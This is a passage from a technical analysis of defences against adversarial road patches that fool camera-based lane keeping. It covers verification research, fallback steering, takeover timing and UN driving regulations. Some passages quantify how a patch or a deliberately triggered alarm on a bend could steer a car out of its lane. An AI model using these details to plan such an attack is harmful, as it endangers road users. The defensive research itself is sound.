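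In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator that takes the car's offset and heading plus ten numbers representing changes in lighting, road texture and surroundings. They assume that every real image lies within a small distance of a generated one. Under that assumption, a verification tool can prove that a car starting from a given position stays in its lane for a set number of steps, whatever the ten numbers are.

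The "semi-probabilistic" part concerns the starting positions, because the tool checks only a random sample of them. If N sampled positions include V that pass, then with confidence 1 − α the share of safe starting positions is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/α)/(2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 positions. If all of them passed, at least 97% of starting positions would be safe, with 95% confidence.

They tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing, on lane following in CARLA, and on a one-tenth-scale F1Tenth race car in a miniature city. For the physical car, they adjusted the image generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs. Their controllers' guarantees lasted much longer than those of earlier controllers, and the controllers drove about as well. But the images were only 8 by 16 pixels, in greyscale, and a generator controlled by ten numbers cannot reproduce every pattern that an attacker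 might print. The guarantee does not hold with a patch in view because the assumption about real images fails.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, dropped the extra numbers because they make the computed sets too wide. Their generator produces one image per state, and they trained it mainly to get right the pixels that influence the controller. This made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator like the one Ma and colleagues used. They tested the method on a braking system in CARLA and three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The proof covers the system with the generator in place of the camera, so it doesn't apply to a real image that differs from the generated one, with or without a patch.

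The same limit applies to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which also verifies a loop with a substitute for the camera. It divides the possible starting states into cells and marks a whole cell as unsafe if any simulated run from it ends in an unsafe state.

The term "adversarial noise" can mislead in this literature. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), it means abrupt sensor errors, such as laser beams bouncing off shiny surfaces, not errors designed to cause a crash. Waite and colleagues verified that a small racing car with a laser scanner could drive safely despite these errors.

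*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects that each shift or rotate in a known way as the state changes. It computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of states, then carries those limits through the controller and the equations of motion to get reachable sets that provably contain every state the system can reach. Bounding one image of 100 by 100 pixels took between 4 and 26 seconds. The tests simulated a pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, but no vehicle.

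This last method comes closest to what a road patch requires. The patch could be modelled as another object, whose outline in the image follows from the car's position. But the objects in these tests have fixed colours, whereas an attacker chooses the colour of every patch pixel, so the method would have to allow for each pixel being anything from black to white. This might be feasible on the images Ma and colleagues used, which have 128 pixels in total, because a patch covering 38% of the image has about 49 pixels. On OpenPilot's input, a patch covering the same share has about 50,000 pixels, and the resulting limits on the steering would probably be too wide to be useful.

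### From a patch bound to a safe region

Nobody appears to have combined a patch certificate with a closed-loop proof. The missing piece is a bound on lane error that holds for every pattern the attacker could print and every position the car could be in. Researchers are still working on such bounds for networks in general. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) uses semidefinite relaxation, which replaces a hard question about a network with a looser optimization problem that a computer can solve.

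The agreement bound for masking offers another route. Engineers would still have to measure ε, the error with a mask in place, just as Hsieh and colleagues measured how often LaneNet stays inside its disc. But ε depends on masked images of clean roads, which the attacker can't influence.

Once a bound exists, the control side is routine. Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, bound the reachable offset of a simulated lane-keeping car that faces a limited disturbance d. They use a number σ that limits the size of the car's state. On a straight road, it changes at each step according to

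σ(next) = ρ²·σ + μ·d²,

where ρ is a shrink rate and μ a constant. If ρ is below 1, σ levels off at μ·d²/(1 − ρ²), so the guaranteed offset grows in proportion to d. Their disturbance acts on the car's motion, and the simulation has no camera. An engineer would have to rework the calculation so that d enters through the measured lane position instead.

The cart that Hsieh and colleagues studied is simple enough to do this by hand. Its steering law is

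φ = ψ + arctan(K·d/v),

where ψ is the measured heading difference, d now stands for the measured distance to the lane centre, v is 2.8 m/s and K is 0.45 per second. With correct measurements, the steering cancels the heading difference and points the front wheels toward the lane centre.

Suppose a patch shifts and tilts the detected lane, and the cart takes both measurements from a straight line through that lane. Let e(s) be the line's sideways error at a distance s ahead of the front axle. Under the steering law, these wrong measurements make the axle settle at an offset of e(v/K). The final offset therefore depends only on the error at distance v/K, which is 2.8/0.45 = 6.2 m for this cart.

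Suppose the patch bound at 6.2 m is 0.3 m. The axle can then move outward only while its offset is less than 0.3 m. In each 0.1 s step it covers at most K × 0.1 s = 4.5% of the remaining distance to that limit, so it can't overshoot. The region within 0.3 m of the centre is therefore an invariant set, meaning that a cart that starts there stays there. This holds for any pattern the attacker prints, even if the error changes in every step, as long as the error stays within the bound and the steering doesn't reach its limit of 0.61 radians (35°).

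If the bound then lapses, the steering may jump to its limit. If the cart starts 0.3 m off centre and parallel to the lane, it is 1.79 m off centre after seven steps. If the measurements are correct from then on, its offset peaks at 1.80 m and it returns. After eight steps it is 2.06 m off centre, beyond the 2 m at which Hsieh and colleagues count it as unsafe. So the cart can go seven steps (0.7 s) without a guarantee and still recover, or fewer if it already points outward when the bound lapses. The 2 m limit is lenient because it applies to the middle of the front axle, so half the cart is over the line when it reaches the limit.

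At a highway speed of 45 mph with the same K, the distance v/K grows to 45 m, where one pixel of the EON dashcam covers 5 cm of road. Raising K to 1 per second shortens the distance to 20 m but makes the steering react more sharply to every error. The cart model leaves out the steering-rate limit, software delays and tyre slip, all of which would probably widen the region.

The lane bound remains the larger obstacle. For a 1 m square patch, a masked lane model might keep the bound near 0.3 m, which leaves a margin on a highway. Hiding a larger patch could raise the bound to 1.1 m, and then no choice of K can guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

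## What the car does when lane perception cannot be trusted

An alarm indicates that the detected lane may be wrong, but not where the real lane is. Until a driver takes the wheel or the car stops, the software still has to set a steering angle many times a second. A defense can abstain, meaning that it withholds a lane output that can't be trusted. This protects the car only if the fallback steering method does better than following the lane distorted by the patch.

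### Steering without a trusted lane

Engineers can combine the five responses in the table. The durations are for 45 mph in a highway lane.

| Response | What it needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the distrusted line | One line the patch doesn't touch, and the lane width | Until that line fails or the width changes |
| Hold the last trusted path | An earlier lane estimate and the car's measured motion | About 2 s if the path reaches 40 m ahead |
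| Limit steering | A trusted estimate of how the road bends | 2.5 s with a limit of 0.24 m/s² |
| Slow down | Enough room for traffic behind | 5 s to a full stop at 4 m/s² |
| Request a takeover | A driver, and another response in the meantime | Until the driver takes hold |

If only the right lane line passes a check, the car can drop the left one and place the lane centre half a lane width to the left of the right line, using the width from earlier frames. This can work for kilometres, although the car will be off centre wherever the lane widens, such as at an exit. It suits a small patch that touches one line, but the Dirty Road Patch covers both, so an effective check would leave the car no line to steer by. Using a single line also doubles the effect of an undetected error in it. A 0.5 m error moves the lane centre by 0.5 m, compared with 0.25 m when the car uses both lines.

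The car can hold its path by following the last lane estimate it trusted and tracking its own movement with wheel and rotation sensors. If its heading estimate is off by half a degree, it drifts 0.35 m in 2 s at 45 mph, which is acceptable on a highway but too much in a narrow local lane. Every frame that shows the patched stretch of road also shows the patch, so the stored path has to come from a frame in which the patch was too far away to distort the detected lane. At that distance, the path is estimated from few pixels.

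**Limiting steering.** To give the driver 2.5 s before the car has moved 0.735 m sideways, its sideways acceleration must stay below 0.24 m/s². If that limit applied to all steering, the car could follow only bends with a radius above 1,700 m at 45 mph, or 3,600 m at 65 mph, so the limit would have to apply only to departures from the last trusted path. Even then, the car would be moving sideways at 0.6 m/s when the driver took over, so a safe limit would be lower.

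Slowing down gives the driver more time before the car leaves its lane. If the front wheels turn at a constant rate r, a car with speed v and wheelbase L moves v²·r·t³/(6L) sideways in t seconds. At OpenPilot's steering-rate limit, the car reaches a highway lane line in about 1 s at 45 mph and 1.5 s at half that speed. To give the driver 2.5 s, it would have to slow to about 11 mph. Braking from 45 to 11 mph at 4 m/s² takes 48 m, so the car would have to start braking long before the patch takes effect.

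A takeover request ends the need for these responses but doesn't replace them, because the car must keep steering while the driver reacts.

### How early a request has to come

Sato and colleagues take their 2.5 s driver reaction time from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 s to see and recognize a hazard and 0.75 to 1 s to act. A typical successful attack moves the car to the lane line in 0.9 s, so if the car issues a takeover request when the patch first bends the detected lane, the driver responds about 1.6 s after the car touches the line.

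A clear alarm might shorten the recognition time, since the driver would no longer have to spot the hazard. But even with no recognition time, the driver would still need about as long to act as the attack takes. Attackers who lay fewer strips give the driver more time but succeed less often. With six strips instead of fifteen, the attack took 1.63 s and worked in 76% of scenarios.

The limited evidence on takeover times suggests that 2.5 s is optimistic. In the Autopilot simulator study that Sato and colleagues cite, even 6.2 s was too short for 40% of drivers, though this is the failure rate in one situation and not an average takeover time.

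The car has to ask the driver to take over while the patch is still far away, so that the driver is in control before the patch has any effect. The table assumes that the patch takes effect when its near edge is 7 m ahead, as in the main experiments. It gives the distance at which the detector must act and the height of the 36 m patch in the EON dashcam's image at that distance.

| Time allowed for the takeover | Distance at 45 mph | Height in image | Distance at 65 mph | Height in image |
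|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 57 m | 7 rows | 80 m | 4 rows |
| 6.2 s | 132 m | 2 rows | 187 m | 1 row |
| 10 s | 208 m | under 1 row | 298 m | under 1 row |

If a detector waited until the patch was 39 m away at 45 mph, the driver would take the wheel just as the car reached the line. The newer Comma.ai road camera magnifies the scene 2.9 times as much as the EON, which would give 22 rows instead of 7 at 57 m. That might be enough to show a patch on the road, but it is probably too little to tell a faint adversarial pattern from a dusty repair, so an early detector would also react to many ordinary repairs.

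These distances also depend on a clear view. Sato and colleagues studied cars with at least 5 to 9 s of empty road ahead. A car that follows another at a 2 s gap sees the patch only after the leading car has passed over it, less than 2.5 s before reaching the patch itself.

### Rules for supervised cars

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval rules for systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver supervises (SAE Level 2). Each manufacturer declares the conditions in which its system is designed to work. If the system detects that it is outside those conditions, it must notify the driver immediately and go into stand-by, where it no longer steers. It must end its assistance in a way the driver can control. If it detects a failure, it should reduce assistance gradually where that is safe.

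If a defense flags a lane output as unreliable, that would most naturally count as exceeding a system boundary. But Sato and colleagues found that dirty road patches were not listed as an unhandled condition for any of the popular systems they checked. Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer that declares a boundary its system can't detect must show that this inability doesn't make the system unsafe, which would be hard for road patches.

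Stopping steering assistance too abruptly can itself cause a lane departure. If the wheels straighten on a bend with a 500 m radius, the car drifts 0.735 m in 27 m of travel, or 1.3 s at 45 mph. Reducing the assistance gradually avoids this only if the car follows a trusted path while the assistance fades. If the car instead fades out the steering that the patch produced, it would move further toward the line.

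The regulation's limits on steering are too loose to stop a patch attack. Within its boundaries, the system normally has to keep the car in its lane at sideways accelerations up to a value the manufacturer chooses, at most 3 m/s². That acceleration may not change faster than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. A car that used both limits fully would reach a highway lane line in about a second. The regulation also requires that the driver be able to intervene safely at any time, allowing for reaction time, and it lists limited steering output as one way to achieve this. A system that a patch can steer out of its lane in 0.9 s does not meet that standard.

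Driver supervision also has gaps by design. A driver can look away for 5 s before the system must ask them to look back at the road. The system must then intensify that request within 3 s and, within another 5 s, tell the driver to take direct control. At 45 mph the car covers 100 m in the first 5 s, so a whole attack can happen while the driver is looking away and before any warning.

Later versions of the regulation relax supervision further. A first series of amendments lets systems start manoeuvres themselves and omit requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle rules. These amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2025). In June 2026 a UN committee adopted a second series (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). *UN endorsement of new assisted driving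 rules opens door* (2026), a statement from the European road-safety group ETSC, says the new rules allow cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. ETSC objects that eye tracking can't show whether a driver who looks at the road is thinking about it.

Norway's representative raised a similar concern that such systems may come too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). When China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, the chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety deficiencies. When a car meets a road patch, hands-off driving lengthens the time the driver takes to act, the part of the reaction that an alarm can't shorten.

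### Rules for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive the car in its lane on roads with separated traffic, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver resume driving. The regulation lists missing lane markings as an example of an unplanned event, and the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event. It must keep driving in the meantime and intensify the demand within 4 s.

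If the driver doesn't respond to the takeover demand, the system performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. It may not start this until 10 s after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. A patch probably wouldn't count as a severe failure, because the camera and the computer still work. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², and it stops in the safest place it can reach. If it can't change lanes and the markings aren't visible, it has to follow a path based on the surrounding traffic and the road layout.

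If a car at 130 km/h keeps its speed for those 10 s and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², it travels 520 m in the 19 s after the alarm. A stored path of 40 m would last about one second. A single patch is easier to handle, because at that speed the car passes a 36 m patch in little more than a second and then has clean lane lines again. An attacker could lay several patches, though, and the defense would need a reliable way to tell when the road is clean.

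Under this regulation, once a brief alarm has triggered a transition demand, the system can end the demand only when the driver takes over or the minimum-risk manoeuvre begins, even if the lane is visible again two seconds later. After a completed manoeuvre, the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. Filtering out brief alarms would avoid needless stops, but it would leave the car less time to respond to a real patch.

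### Pixels, lines or whole frames

When part of the lane output looks wrong, a designer has to decide how much of it to reject. Rejecting single pixels keeps most of the output, but the software then fits a curve to whatever remains. If the rejected pixels are the real paint, the curve follows the false line with no sign that anything is missing. Pixel-level abstention works only if the software also counts the gaps and rejects lines with too many.

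We can use the error rates of the lane-line check by Xu and colleagues to estimate the difference between rejecting a line and rejecting a frame. When set to reject 5% of true lines, the check accepted 2% of fake lines in the test with patches that shrink with distance. The table gives estimates under the assumption that a patch bends both lines and that the check's errors on the two lines are independent.

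| Rule | Clean frames without a lane | Attacked frames in which the car follows a fake line |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the frame if either line fails | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| Drop a failing line, and reject the frame only if both fail | 0.25% | 4.0% |

If the errors on the two lines always coincided, both rules would lose 5% of clean frames and miss 2% of attacked ones. Real errors probably lie between these extremes, because a shadow or a worn surface often affects both lines.

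A stricter detection threshold misses fewer attacks but leaves the car without a lane estimate more often. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by, so each alarm interrupts the function for longer than the frame that caused it. At 12 false alarms an hour, the rate in one of the earlier examples, a 10 s pause after each would make the function unavailable for two minutes an hour.

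The car probably should not use one threshold for every response, because some responses do much more harm than others when the alarm is false. In the earlier illustration of rare attacks and common repairs, about one alarm in 100,000 came from a real patch. At that rate, a response is justified only if missing an attack does more than 100,000 times as much harm as responding needlessly. Holding a good path for a second does almost no harm and could meet that condition. A takeover request tries the driver's patience, and a stop on a motorway can cause a crash. A sensible design would therefore hold the path and limit steering on weak evidence, and request a takeover only on stronger evidence or when the trusted path is about to run out.

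### Triggering the alarm on purpose

An attacker who can't steer the car may be able to switch off its automated steering, which engineers call a denial-of-service attack. Certified detection doesn't prevent this. For image classifiers, according to Zhou and colleagues, the usual advice after an alarm is to discard the suspicious image or pass it to another process, but a car can't ignore the road ahead.

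CrossCert can rule out alarms that an attacker triggers on purpose, at best for 79% of the small CIFAR-10 images and 45% of ImageNet images. Doing this on the road would require recovering the lane behind the patch, which masking can't do for a patch as large as the Dirty Road Patch.

How much danger a defense adds depends on its type. Any odd sheet on the road might trigger a detector that reacts to strange-looking surfaces, which gives attackers an easy new target. To trigger a detector that compares masked lane estimates, an attacker has to disturb the lane estimate itself, for example by covering the paint, which would also disturb a car without the defense.

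It is commonly argued that losing a convenience function is better than leaving the lane, which is mostly right for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel of a supervised car. On a straight road at 65 mph, a car that stops steering with a heading error of half a degree reaches the line in 2.9 s, slightly longer than the 2.5 s reaction time. On a gentle highway bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it reaches the line in only 1.3 s if the wheels straighten. An attacker could therefore place a sheet that triggers the alarm at the start of a bend, and the loss of steering would take the car out of its lane, as the Dirty Road Patch does. On bends, the argument holds only if the car can follow a trusted path until the driver has taken over.

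A false alarm can be dangerous in a car without an attentive driver. Under Regulation 157, it can end with the car stopped in a live motorway lane, and the same patch could stop one car after another. Sato and colleagues point out that even a successful emergency stop can't prevent a collision if the vehicle behind fails to stop in time. The problem is greater for cars with no driver to take over. The first UN regulation for such vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, relies on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). For a system that depends on painted lines, that argument would have to cover false alarms triggered by attackers as well as patches that make lanes appear to bend.

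A second source of lane position would help most. LiDAR, which measures reflected laser light, can detect lane paint by its reflectivity, and a detailed map shows where the lane runs without any view of the paint. Sato and colleagues consider maps more feasible for supervised cars, because LiDAR was expensive at the time and carmakers rarely fitted it to such cars. They also warn that errors in the car's estimated position would make the map and the camera disagree even on roads without a patch. Those errors would also affect steering if the car followed the map during an alarm.
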